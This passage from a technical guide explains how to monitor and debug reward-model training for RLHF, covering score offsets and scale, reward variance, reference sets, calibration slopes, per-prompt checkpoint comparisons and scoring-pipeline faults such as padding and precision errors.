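The score level matters when a developer compares scores with a fixed number. The reward model described earlier scores casual conversation around 2 and programming around −3, so keeping only responses that score above zero as training data would remove most of the programming answers, however good they are. Keeping the top 10 per cent of all responses would also favour casual conversation, but keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt would not.

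A score threshold only makes sense if a score of zero has a meaning. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) defines zero by adding an outside option, which lets people reject all the responses on offer. A score is then the log-odds that someone would choose the response over the outside option, so a negative score means that most people would reject it. Ordinary preference pairs record which response people preferred, but not whether they would have accepted either one.

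An offset in the scores doesn't affect a filter on margins, but a change of scale does. If a developer keeps only pairs with a margin above 2 and the scores double between checkpoints, the filter will keep every pair that previously had a margin above 1.

Some developers clip rewards to limit extreme values, but clipping can erase the difference between a better response and a worse one. With limits of −5 and 5, scores of 4 and 3 pass through unchanged. If both scores rise by 3, they become 7 and 6, and the code clips both to 5. The two responses then receive the same reward, so the reward no longer favors the better one.

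### Combining several reward models

Developers often add the scores of separate reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. The models' offsets cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt, but their scales determine how much each model affects the result. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while response B scores 1 and 1.5. A wins by 3 to 2.5. If the safety model trains for longer and its scores triple, B wins by 5.5 to 5, even though neither model has changed its ranking.

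Offsets cause trouble when developers combine several models of the same quality in an ensemble, hoping that their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. They warn that the median and minimum are "meaningless" if each model has its own offset. The invented example below shows why. Models 1 and 2 score response A 1 point higher than response B, and model 3 scores B 3 points higher than A. The last two columns add offsets of 10, −10 and 0 to the scores from models 1, 2 and 3.

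| | A, no offsets | B, no offsets | A, with offsets | B, with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
| Model 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −1.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |

The offsets don't change which response each model scores higher, but the response with the higher median switches from A to B, and the one with the higher minimum switches from B to A. The median is now always model 3's score and the minimum is always model 2's, so each rule uses a single model, selected by its arbitrary offset. The mean still favours B by the same amount. Subtracting the standard deviation is meant to penalise disagreement, but the offsets alone raise the standard deviation from 1.2 to 10.1.

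Much smaller offsets, such as the 1 to 2.5 points between Huang and colleagues' seeds, can also reverse a choice when the margins are around 1 point. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty to keep offsets from differing and still found that taking the minimum score was worse than the other methods, so offsets weren't its only weakness.

### When the scores are too close together

A narrow score distribution can slow learning. In the example with two responses, the average gradient was 0.25 when the scores differed by 1 point. If they differed by 0.1, it would be 0.025, and plain gradient descent would learn a tenth as fast.

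Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores for one prompt across responses sampled from the policy, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. They derive a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

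Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 5 points apart. The variance is 6.25 if the policy writes each half the time, but 0.49 if it writes one of them 98 per cent of the time. Score differences between prompts don't count towards reward variance, so a histogram of scores can be wide even when reward variance is low.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the true standard of quality. They trained five reward models on its preferences, then made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth model ranked every pair correctly, while the other five ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs correctly on responses from the starting policy. But the sixth model's reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the policy's true reward rose significantly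 more slowly with it.

Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only a few models, one of them deliberately extreme, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. When training continued for long enough with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could even fall.

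The researchers also compared four public reward models with different starting policies. The least accurate model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most. Because of its errors, it did not produce the largest gain in true quality.

These results don't justify multiplying the scores by a large number. Tripling them raises the variance ninefold but has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by three. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. Their theorem also assumes gradient descent with very small steps, whereas Adam would partly make up for uniformly small gradients.

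The implications for GRPO are less clear. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) says that Razin and colleagues' experiments showed that low variance slowed GRPO too, and proposes adjusting a reward model's scores to increase their variance. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which should cancel the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor. If low variance does slow GRPO, the cause must be something other than scale, such as which responses the reward model scores almost equally.

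### Same accuracy, different policies

Two checkpoints can have the same accuracy and still train different policies. Suppose both rank the same 75 per cent of pairs correctly, but every margin has size 1 in the earlier checkpoint and size 3 in the later one. Best-of-N would pick the same responses with either. In reinforcement learning at β = 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response by 2.7, and a margin of 3 multiplies them by 20. In the quarter of pairs that both checkpoints rank wrongly, the later one therefore favours the worse response by the same factor of 20.

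Raising β to 3 for the later checkpoint would restore the original ideal policy, but only because every margin grew by the same factor. If the margins had tripled on safety prompts and stayed at 1 on reasoning prompts, no single β would restore the policy on both. At β = 3, the odds on safety prompts would return to 2.7, but the odds on reasoning prompts would fall to 1.4.

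## Which measurements should be logged, and on which data?

Training logs usually average the scores of recent batches. These averages move when either the reward model or the prompts change, so you can't tell from the log which one caused a shift. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but makes it harder to see when the scores changed. The mean over 100 batches has a tenth of the standard error of a single batch mean, but it also spans 100 training steps, so a sudden jump in scores looks gradual. If the data file groups prompts by topic, averaging over more batches may not help.

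A reference set is a fixed collection of prompts and responses that the developer keeps out of training and rescores at every checkpoint. Because the texts never change, any change in their average score comes from the reward model or the scoring code.

### Building the reference set

The prompts should include a known number from each data source, such as 100 from each of five, so that the developer can plot each source's scores separately. If conversation scores rise by 2 while programming scores fall by 2, the average over equal numbers of prompts from both stays the same.

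Each prompt needs several responses. Four is a workable number: one chosen and one rejected response from held-out preference data, plus two generated by the policy that will later train against the reward model. The policy's responses need no human labels, because most of the statistics below use only the scores. The developer should generate these responses once and save them. If the policy later changes a lot, the developer can add its newer responses as a second set, keeping the first set unchanged so that its scores remain comparable throughout training.

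Results from Hong and colleagues support including responses from the policy. They built four validation sets by combining familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or unfamiliar language models. The familiar models were the 17 whose responses appeared in the training data, and the unfamiliar ones were four others. Agreement with ArmoRM's rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from about 0.55 to 0.725 in the charts for new prompts answered by familiar models, and from about 0.45 to 0.625 for familiar prompts answered by unfamiliar models. Changing the models that wrote the responses was therefore a harder test than changing the prompts, and a reference set drawn only from the preference data would not include that test.

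It's safest to save the exact token IDs along with the text, because the chat template, end marker and length limit all affect them. Padding and numerical precision should also stay fixed, since libraries differ in both. The sample code in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, a guide to an open-source training library, loads a finished reward model in bfloat16 and takes the score at the last position. This works because the code is written for left-padded texts. The Allen Institute for AI's equivalent guide, *Reward Modeling (RM)*, describes a tokeniser that pads on the right. On right-padded texts, OpenRLHF's scoring line would read the score at a padding token for every text except the longest in the batch.

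Numerical precision can also change between training and use. Hugging Face's trainer loads a model in float32 by default, while NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* gives an example that scores a policy's responses in bfloat16. A developer can rescore all checkpoints in one precision, then rescore the final checkpoint in the precision that policy training will use.

Before trusting any curve, the developer should score one checkpoint twice, changing the order of the responses and the batch size the second time. The two sets of scores should agree apart from rounding. Any remaining difference is the noise floor, and smaller changes between checkpoints can't be distinguished from noise.

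Scoring the reference set takes a moderate amount of compute. Five hundred prompts with four responses each make 2,000 texts, or 40,000 scorings over 20 checkpoints. A run on 51,200 pairs, the size that Hong and colleagues used, processes 102,400 responses. Training on a response takes roughly three times as much compute as scoring it, so the reference set would add about 13 per cent to the run's compute if the texts have similar lengths.

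### Level, spread and tails

Write s_ij for the score of response j to prompt i, with N prompts and K responses to each. Then

prompt mean: M_i = (1/K) Σ_j s_ij

score level: L = (1/N) Σ_i M_i

between-prompt variance: B² = (1/N) Σ_i (M_i − L)²

within-prompt variance: W² = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_j (s_ij − M_i)²

The score level L shows drift that the prompts share. Changes in each prompt's mean score show offsets that move in different directions and cancel in L. B measures the spread of scores between prompts, W measures the spread within them, and B² + W² equals the variance of all the scores. In the earlier example, one prompt's responses scored 5 and 4 and the other's scored −4 and −5, which gives B = 4.5 and W = 0.5. If the same four scores were instead 5 and −5 for one prompt and 4 and −4 for the other, B would be 0 and W ≈ 4.5.

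B includes some of the variation within prompts, because each prompt mean is an average of only K responses. If the responses are a random sample, subtracting W²/(K − 1) from B² removes the expected contribution of that variation. With K = 4 and W = 2, the correction is 1.33.

Quantiles describe the tails of the score distribution, and the 99th percentile of 2,000 scores is much steadier than the maximum because it depends on about 20 responses instead of one. A useful set is the 1st, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 95th and 99th percentiles, computed on the raw scores and again after subtracting each prompt's mean. If only the raw scores develop a long tail, the cause is a group of prompts with unusually high or low mean scores. If the scores split into two clusters, the 25th and 75th percentiles move apart while the outer percentiles change little, and a histogram can confirm the split.

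The same percentiles of the held-out margins show differences between pairs that are lost in an average. The lowest percentiles cover the pairs that the model gets most wrong. If the 99th percentile rises while the median stays steady, the margins are growing for a minority of pairs, as in the skewed distances that Hong and colleagues observed.

### Accuracy, held-out loss and the calibration slope

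Accuracy, the held-out loss and the calibration slope need labelled pairs. The reference set's 500 pairs are rather few for this, since an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. A separate set of several thousand held-out pairs, scored less often, gives more precise estimates.

Hugging Face counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie counts as a mistake. Logging the share of ties next to the accuracy is therefore useful, especially when the scores are in bfloat16.

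The held-out loss depends on both the ranking and the size of the margins, and the calibration slope helps to separate the two. It is the positive number c that minimises

average of −log σ(c · m)

over the held-out pairs, where m is the margin. If c is 1, no common rescaling of the margins would lower the loss. A slope below 1 means that the margins are too wide for the model's accuracy, and a slope above 1 means that they are too narrow. A reply in the forum thread *Reward Model reward value range* describes the same fit with a temperature T, which divides the scores instead of multiplying them, so c = 1/T.

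For the earlier model with margins of size 3 and a calibration slope of 0.37, rescaling lowers the held-out loss from 0.80 to 0.56, so the scale of the scores accounts for 0.24 of the original loss. Logging this difference alongside the rescaled loss shows whether a rising held-out loss comes from wider margins or less accurate ranking of the responses. The developer should fit c on one half of the pairs and compute the rescaled loss on the other half, because using the same pairs for both would make the rescaled loss look too low.

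Preference files list the chosen response first, so every pair has the same label, "first". A logistic regression with an intercept can therefore fit every label by making the intercept infinitely large. The developer should leave the intercept out or shuffle the order within each pair. Even then, c has no finite value if the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, for the same reason that the margins had no finite optimum.

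A pooled slope can also be wrong for individual sources when they differ. Suppose the model ranks 75 per cent of both safety and reasoning pairs correctly, with margins of size 3 on safety and 0.5 on reasoning. The slopes are 0.37 for safety and 2.2 for reasoning. With equal numbers of pairs, the pooled slope is 0.43, close to the safety slope because the wider safety margins have more influence on the fit. Multiplying the reasoning margins by the pooled slope would cut them by more than half, when they should more than double.

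### Norms inside the network

If the margins grow, the developer may want to know which part of the network is responsible. Hong and colleagues split a score into three factors:

score = |w| · |h| · cos ψ

Here w is the score head's weight vector, h the hidden state and ψ the angle between them. If the head has a bias, it is added to this product. The same split works for the margin:

margin = |w| · |h_chosen − h_rejected| · cos φ

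where φ is the angle between the head and the difference of the two hidden states. Suppose one pair's margin doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. If the head's norm stayed at 1, the distance between the hidden states grew from 12 to 16 and the cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the distance accounts for a factor of 1.33 and the cosine for a factor of 1.5. The developer should calculate this pair by pair, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages.

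The logs should include the norm of the score head, the mean and spread of the hidden-state norms, and the distances and cosines for the labelled pairs. They can also include effective rank. The cosine between the current head and the initial head measures how far the head has turned. If the head's weights stay exactly the same for hundreds of steps, it may not be training. This can happen with LoRA, for which Hugging Face's documentation recommends explicitly including the score head among the modules to train and save.

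Gradient norms help to locate abrupt changes. Hugging Face's trainer logs the gradient norm before clipping and has a default limit of 1, so a logged value of 5 means that the trainer scaled that gradient to a fifth of its size. The share of steps above the limit shows whether clipping is occasional or constant. A separate norm for the score head's gradient distinguishes a surge in the head from one in the layers below. These measurements should be logged at every step, because less frequent logging can miss a spike.

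Developers can also compare the gradient lengths of chosen and rejected scores to investigate why the score level drifts. This needs a separate gradient calculation for each response, so a few dozen pairs are more practical than the whole reference set.

### Comparing two checkpoints

None of these curves shows directly whether the reward model has changed its mind about the responses. For that, the developer can plot each reference response's new score against its old score and fit a straight line:

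new score = a · old score + b + residual

The intercept b is the shift, the slope a is the stretch, and the residuals are the rest of the change, which represents changed judgement. The fit chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

The table applies this to three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Their initial scores are 1, 0 and −1. The last column is Kendall's τ between the old and new scores, which equals the share of response pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

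| New scores of A, B, C | Mean | Standard deviation | Stretch a | Shift b | Residuals | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.63 | 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3.2, 5.0, 0.8 | 3 | 1.72 | 1.2 | 3 | −1, 2, −1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.16 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation, so they would look alike on a chart of level and spread. In the first row, the model has doubled every gap and added 3. In the second, B now scores higher than A, so best-of-N sampling would pick a different response.

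The bottom row shows why the residuals and the rank correlation are both necessary. The order hasn't changed, so τ hasn't either, but the gap between A and B has grown from 1 to 4 while the gap between B and C is still 1. That change would alter the policy in reinforcement learning.

Dividing the residuals' sum of squares by the sum of squares of the new scores around their prompt means gives the share of the new within-prompt variance that the old scores don't explain. This share is 0 in the first row, 6/8.88 = 0.68 in the second and 1.5/14 = 0.11 in the third.

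### Why each prompt needs its own intercept

Fitting a single intercept across many prompts gives wrong answers, because the pairwise loss lets each prompt's offset move separately. In the earlier example, the responses to one prompt score 5 and 4, and the responses to the other score −4 and −5. If each prompt's responses score 0.5 and −0.5 at the next checkpoint, every margin is still 1, so the model's preferences haven't changed. But a single line through the four points has a slope of 0.012, as if the scores had almost collapsed, and leaves nearly all the variation in the residuals, where it would be mistaken for changed judgement. With a separate intercept for each prompt, the slope is a = 1, the shifts are −4.5 and 4.5, and the residuals are zero.

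Write x_ij for the old scores and y_ij for the new ones, with prompt means X_i and Y_i. The fit with separate intercepts is

a = Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − X_i)(y_ij − Y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − X_i)²

b_i = Y_i − a · X_i

residual e_ij = y_ij − a · x_ij − b_i

This is ordinary least squares on scores with each prompt's mean subtracted, which economists call a fixed-effects regression. It isn't an established test for reward models, though a similar formula appears in work on ranking. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* applies a slope and an intercept to one model's scores and sets any negative results to zero before a second model learns from them. The researchers tuned those two numbers to improve the second model, whereas the slope and intercept here measure what has changed.

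The intercept b_i can be misleading if the old scores are far from zero. If three responses score 21, 20 and 19 and later 22, 20 and 18, then a is 2 and b is −20, although the prompt's mean score hasn't changed. The change in the prompt mean, Y_i − X_i, is a clearer measure of the shift, and it is zero here. The two measures agree in the three-response table because the old mean there was zero. The average of Y_i − X_i across prompts is the drift in the score level, and its standard deviation shows how unevenly the offsets moved.

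A developer should also calculate the rank correlation τ within each prompt and average the results. Suppose 100 prompts have two responses each, and the prompts' offsets are so far apart that no prompt's scores overlap with another's. If the model reversed its preference on every prompt, τ within each prompt would be −1. But τ over all 200 responses would be 0.99, because only 100 of the 19,900 pairs share a prompt. The share of prompts whose top-scoring response changed is also useful to anyone planning to use best-of-N.

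The stretch a can differ between sources, so it needs a separate fit for each source as well as a pooled one. Scoring several responses per prompt helps. Two responses give only one score gap, and if that gap changes, that prompt alone can't show whether the model has stretched its scores or now rates the two responses differently relative to each other.

Each checkpoint should be compared with the previous one to detect jumps, and with a fixed early checkpoint to detect slow changes that accumulate. The slopes from successive comparisons don't multiply to the overall slope unless the residuals are zero. A checkpoint from after the warm-up is a better baseline than one from step 0, when the score head is random and its scores reflect little judgement.

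Large residuals aren't necessarily bad, because a model's relative scores should change as it learns. Only labelled pairs can show whether those changes are improvements. The calibration slope links the two kinds of measurement. If the held-out margins double with no residuals, the slope halves exactly. If the margins double but the slope falls by less than half, the relative scores have changed in a way that justifies some of the wider margins.

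### What training libraries log

The table compares the reward-model metrics that two libraries' documentation lists. The Hugging Face column describes its TRL library as of August 2026.

| Measurement | Hugging Face | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, accuracy and average margin | Yes | Yes |
| Average chosen and rejected scores | Pooled only | Separately |
| Lowest and highest scores | Averaged over the logging interval | Not listed |
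| Gradient norm | Yes, before clipping | Not listed |
| Metrics on held-out pairs | Only if the developer turns on evaluation | Listed |
| Spread within and between prompts, quantiles, calibration slope | Not listed | Not listed |

You can calculate the chosen and rejected means from Hugging Face's pooled mean and average margin. The chosen mean is the pooled mean plus half the margin, and the rejected mean is the pooled mean minus half the margin. At step 1000 of the invented log, the pooled mean was 1.5 and the margin was 1.2, so the chosen mean was 2.1 and the rejected mean was 0.9.

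The default settings are a bigger obstacle to diagnosis than the list of metrics. By default, Hugging Face's trainer runs for three epochs and does not evaluate on held-out data, so the loss and accuracy logged in the second and third epochs come from pairs the model has already seen. It saves a checkpoint only every 500 steps, so a 400-step run would leave no intermediate model to rescore. It also filters invalid losses out of the logged average, which can hide the first sign of a numerical failure.

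According to NVIDIA's guide to NeMo RL, its reinforcement learning library, each validation set appears under its own name in the log, which makes it easy to follow each data source separately. Developers can also select checkpoints by the loss on one particular set. Neither this guide nor OpenRLHF's lists the score statistics that the reward-model trainer records. OpenRLHF's sample command writes a log entry at every step but sets the checkpoint interval to −1, so a developer who wants intermediate models should set it to a number of steps.

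None of these guides describes a fixed reference set or a comparison of the same responses across checkpoints. Hugging Face's trainer accepts several evaluation sets and a user-written function for extra metrics, which is enough to compute quantiles and the calibration slope. For prompts with more than two responses, a separate scoring script is simpler because the trainer expects pairs. It also avoids the trainer's length filter, which would drop long responses from the reference set.

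### Error bars

The average score of the reference set at one checkpoint is exact for those responses, apart from the noise floor. Error bars are needed to generalise from the 500 prompts to others like them. As with batch averages, the sample size is the number of prompts. If the prompt means have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the average score is 3/√500, or 0.13.

The change between two checkpoints can be estimated much more precisely than the level at either one, because both are measured on the same prompts. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the changes in prompt means, divided by √N. If the level falls by 0.2 over 400 prompts and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04, a fifth of the fall. Separate error bars around the two levels would overlap and hide the fall.

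Matching the two checkpoints' results on each held-out pair also makes a change in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that out of 1,000 held-out pairs from different prompts, 40 change from wrong to right between two checkpoints and 20 change from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 1.9 points at an accuracy of 75 per cent, and the rise would look like chance.

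The other statistics have no such simple formula, but the bootstrap works for most of them. It draws N prompts at random from the reference set, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses to each prompt together with their old and new scores, and recalculates the statistic. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the error bar. Drawing separately within each source keeps the mix of sources fixed. The method is least reliable for extreme quantiles, since the 1st percentile of 1,000 margins depends on about ten pairs.

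These error bars cover only the variation from the choice of prompts. To estimate how much results vary between training runs, the developer needs several seeds. Even four seeds give only a rough estimate. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between seeds could plausibly be 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimated one.

### No universal alarm threshold

There appears to be no general threshold for a dangerous shift, stretch or residual. WalkingLabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, part of an online course, lists drastic score changes on the same samples across model versions as a warning sign, but doesn't define "drastic" numerically. It suggests that such changes may mean the policy's outputs have contaminated the reward model. A harmless change in prompt offsets would also change scores a lot, so the warning is more useful after separating the shift from the residuals.

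An alarm threshold set at a fixed number of standard errors isn't reliable. Ten statistics for five sources at 20 checkpoints make 1,000 values. If these were independent and nothing had changed, about 50 would still fall outside their 95 per cent ranges. With a very large reference set, even a trivial shift would be statistically significant.

A developer can set better limits based on how the scores will be used. If a filter discards responses that score below zero, the developer can limit how many reference responses cross zero between checkpoints. For best-of-N, the developer can limit how often the top response changes between checkpoints. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, stretching the scores is equivalent to changing β, so the limit on the stretch depends on how large a change in β the developer would accept.

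## How can the causes be told apart?

Developers should run the quickest tests first, because a few minutes of rescoring can save days of retraining. They first rescore one checkpoint under different settings, then compare checkpoints on the reference set, then split that comparison by data source, and retrain only as the last step.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows how comparing seeds before checking measurement noise can mislead. The researchers labelled training problems by difficulty, using a language model's success rate, and the labels differed between models trained with different seeds. But when they relabelled the problems with one fixed checkpoint, changing only the sampled responses, the labels still differed about 81 per cent as much. Comparing seeds alone would have made what was mostly measurement noise look like an effect of training. Scoring saved reference responses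 with a reward model involves no sampling, so repeated measurements should agree much more closely.

### Rescoring one checkpoint

The first test is to score the reference set twice with the same settings, reloading the checkpoint each time. If the checkpoint is missing its score head, loading it creates a random replacement. Without a reload, both passes use the same replacement, so the problem can go unnoticed. With dropout off, the two sets of scores should be identical or nearly identical.

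Next, the developer changes the batch size and the padding. For example, a short script by the GitHub user vwxyzjn scores four summaries with padding on the right, then with padding on both sides of the text, and then scores two of them in a smaller batch.

An even simpler test is to put several copies of one text in the same batch and check that their scores match. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, gave five identical copies scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The software raised no error. A model that handled batches correctly gave −1.1133 five times.

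If the scores depend on the batch, testing texts of equal length can show whether padding is the cause. Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, a page from a software library's documentation, describes a diagnostic that tests equal-length and padded batches separately. It checks gradients, but the same logic works for scores. If the discrepancy appears only in padded batches, the code is probably mishandling the padding. If it also appears in equal-length batches, the attention routine or the numerical precision is the more likely cause.

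The third test repeats the scoring in float32. In *Output inconsistency when using LLM batch inference compared to single input*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that a language model's raw outputs in bfloat16 changed depending on whether a text was processed alone or in a batch. In float32, the printed values from the two methods agreed to about four decimal places. The outputs also differed between formats. For what appears to be the same text, the first three were 6.94, 8.94 and 5.94 in bfloat16 and 7.61, 9.93 and 6.77 in float32. These gaps of 0.7 to 1.0 are too large to come from rounding the final number, so the errors must have built up in earlier layers. A similar gap in reward scores would look like drift if a developer scored one checkpoint in bfloat16 and the next in float32.

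### How large a difference matters

A discrepancy of 0.02 can't explain a drift of 5 points, but it can reverse the ranking of two responses whose scores differ by 0.01. The developer should therefore compare the discrepancy with both the change under investigation and the typical margin between paired responses.

Interconnects measured how batch size affects a strong reward model's scores on 985 pairs. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 20 changed the mean chosen score from 4.25 to 4.24, the mean margin from 2.64 to 2.63, and accuracy from 76.4 to 77.6 per cent. The article concludes that an error of 1 to 3 per cent is unavoidable in most accuracy results. A one-point gain between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless both were scored with the same settings.

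A weaker model's accuracy changed much more, from 43.1 per cent at a batch size of 1 to 47.7 per cent at 5, although the average scores differed by less than 0.001. Ties could explain this. If the software truncates a long prompt, it may cut off both responses and leave two identical texts. Scored one at a time, they tie, and the pair counts as wrong. In larger batches, tiny numerical differences break the tie at random, so about half of these pairs count as right. The 45 extra correct pairs would then imply about 90 ties. Interconnects doesn't give the number of ties, but accuracy was almost the same at both batch sizes (46.6 and 46.7 per cent) with truncation off and the padding moved to the left.

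### A fault that rescoring misses

If the scoring script uses the wrong chat template every time, all three tests can pass. The weaker model above gave chosen and rejected responses average scores of 3.61 and 3.77 with the correct template, but 2.68 and 2.77 with the wrong one. Both averages fell by about a point, while accuracy changed only from 45.2 to 46.6 per cent.

A change of template between two checkpoints could therefore be mistaken for a harmless shift in the score level. This model's stable accuracy doesn't show that its rankings were preserved, because the accuracy was close to chance anyway. To find such a fault, one can run a text from a training batch through the scoring script and check that the token IDs match exactly.

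If any of these tests fails, the developer should fix the scoring code and rescore every checkpoint. The model needs retraining only if the fault also affected the scores used in the training loss.

### Comparing checkpoints and data sources

Once the scores are reproducible, the developer can fit the shift, stretch and residuals between checkpoints, with a separate intercept for each prompt. Both checkpoints must score the same saved responses, because the average can also move when the responses change. In *CodeScaler* (2026), the average score of a policy's new responses rose from 1.73 to 8.82 as the policy trained against the reward model, and the share of negative scores fell from 32.2 to 2.1 per cent. The policy also solved more problems as training continued, so the rise reflected at least some real improvement.

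The next step is to repeat the comparison for each data source, because splitting by topic alone may be too coarse. Reward models can also memorise details of how a dataset was collected. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets, then compared the probability models gave to the human choice when the pair was in their training data and when it wasn't. A large gap means the model had to memorise the pair.

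In one dataset, the gap depended strongly on which of 21 language models had written the responses. In the other, the gap was unusually large for annotators with less education, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment. Splitting the reference set by the model that wrote each response and by the round of annotation is worthwhile when the data include these details, because an overall average could hide a reward model that is getting better on one group and worse on another.

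### Retraining as a test

Before repeating an entire run, the developer can replay the part that went wrong. If the reference scores jump between two checkpoints, the developer restarts training from the earlier one, with the saved optimiser state and the same order of batches. If the jump recurs, the developer replays that part again with the suspect batches moved later. If the jump then moves with those batches, the data is probably the cause.

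If the instability still appears at the same step after the developer moves the batches, the next test is to replay the original order at half the learning rate. It is better to move the batches first, because a lower learning rate also weakens the effect of a bad batch. Frequent checkpoints shorten the replays. *RLBFF* saved one every 50 steps.

A full run with another seed comes next, before any full run with a lower learning rate. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a difference came from the new learning rate or would have appeared anyway. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that fine-tuned language models varied about twice as much between training runs as the usual error bar for sampling would suggest. For reward models, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* that three seeds of the same recipe had accuracies of 74.3, 74.9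 and 74.6 per cent and average margin sizes of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46. In that setting, margins 8 per cent wider in a second run would not be unusual.

Runs with different seeds also need the per-prompt fit. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten score heads to one partly trained language model and continued training. The variance between the ten scores for each response ranged from 3 to 14, which the paper interprets as meaningful disagreement about preferences. But raw scores also include each head's arbitrary offset, so part of that variance may be harmless. Subtracting each head's average score for the prompt would separate the offsets from the disagreement.

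Changing one seed at a time can help separate the effect of the data order from that of the score head's starting weights. Hugging Face's trainer has a separate seed setting for the data order. If a jump stays at the same step when only the starting weights change, but moves when the data order changes, the data are the more likely cause.

### From pattern to cause

The table starts with the faults that are cheapest to find.

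| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint gives different scores | Scoring fault | Change batch size, padding and precision one at a time | Repair the pipeline and rescore |
| Level moves, order within prompts is stable | Free prompt offsets | Residuals are near the noise floor, accuracy is steady and token IDs match | Continue, and update fixed thresholds |
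| One source's level moves alone | Offsets in that source, or a change in its formatting | Check the order within the source and compare token IDs | Continue if both are unchanged; repair if tokens differ |
| Spread grows, held-out loss rises, accuracy holds | Margins too wide for the accuracy | Calibration slope falls below 1 and the rescaled loss stays flat | Continue for best-of-N; otherwise choose an earlier checkpoint or rescale |
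| Spread grows, held-out loss also falls | Ordinary learning | Calibration slope stays near or above 1 | Continue |
| Order changes between checkpoints | Learning, memorisation or unstable steps | Count held-out pairs that become right or wrong, by source | Continue if accuracy rises; choose an earlier checkpoint if it falls; retrain if the order keeps swinging |
| Training metrics step at epoch boundaries | Memorised pairs | Held-out curves stay smooth | Choose the epoch with the best held-out results |
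| Training averages jump, reference scores don't | Different prompts in each batch | Rescore those batches with one fixed checkpoint | Continue; shuffle grouped data in future runs |
| Reference scores jump within a few steps | Large steps, a bad batch or a faulty restart | Replay from the checkpoint before the jump | Retrain from that checkpoint |

Some inferences in the table follow from the mathematics. If the score changes while the weights and the text stay the same, the change must come from the scoring computation. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the preferences, and multiplying all the margins by the same positive factor doesn't change the accuracy.

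Inferring a cause from the scores is less reliable than predicting how a cause will affect them. A uniform shift could come from a free offset or a wrong chat template, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. A jump that appears only in the training averages usually means that the batches differ, but it could also occur if the model had memorised its training pairs. That is why the table includes rescoring the same batches with a fixed checkpoint. If the jump is still there, the prompts caused it.

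The order of the tests, the choice between continuing and stopping, and numerical alarms are all rules of thumb. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL divergence above 15 as a sign that a policy has moved too far from its reference model. It also recommends returning to an earlier checkpoint when a policy's reward rises while its quality falls. This advice is sensible when the reward model is frozen, but a rising average score during reward-model training is not a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

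### How the table fares against published runs

Verhoeven and colleagues saw the training loss drop sharply at the start of each new epoch in all 25 runs on one dataset. The gradient norm jumped at the same points. The timing shows that the jumps came from seeing familiar pairs again, although they could easily be mistaken for a sign that the learning rate was too high. In five runs that continued for ten epochs, the loss kept dropping in the same way.

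These models also show why the developer needs to check accuracy when the held-out loss rises. Both loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 per cent on one dataset and from 72 to 69 per cent on the other. Multiplying the scores by a constant couldn't have recovered the lost accuracy, so an earlier checkpoint was the better choice.

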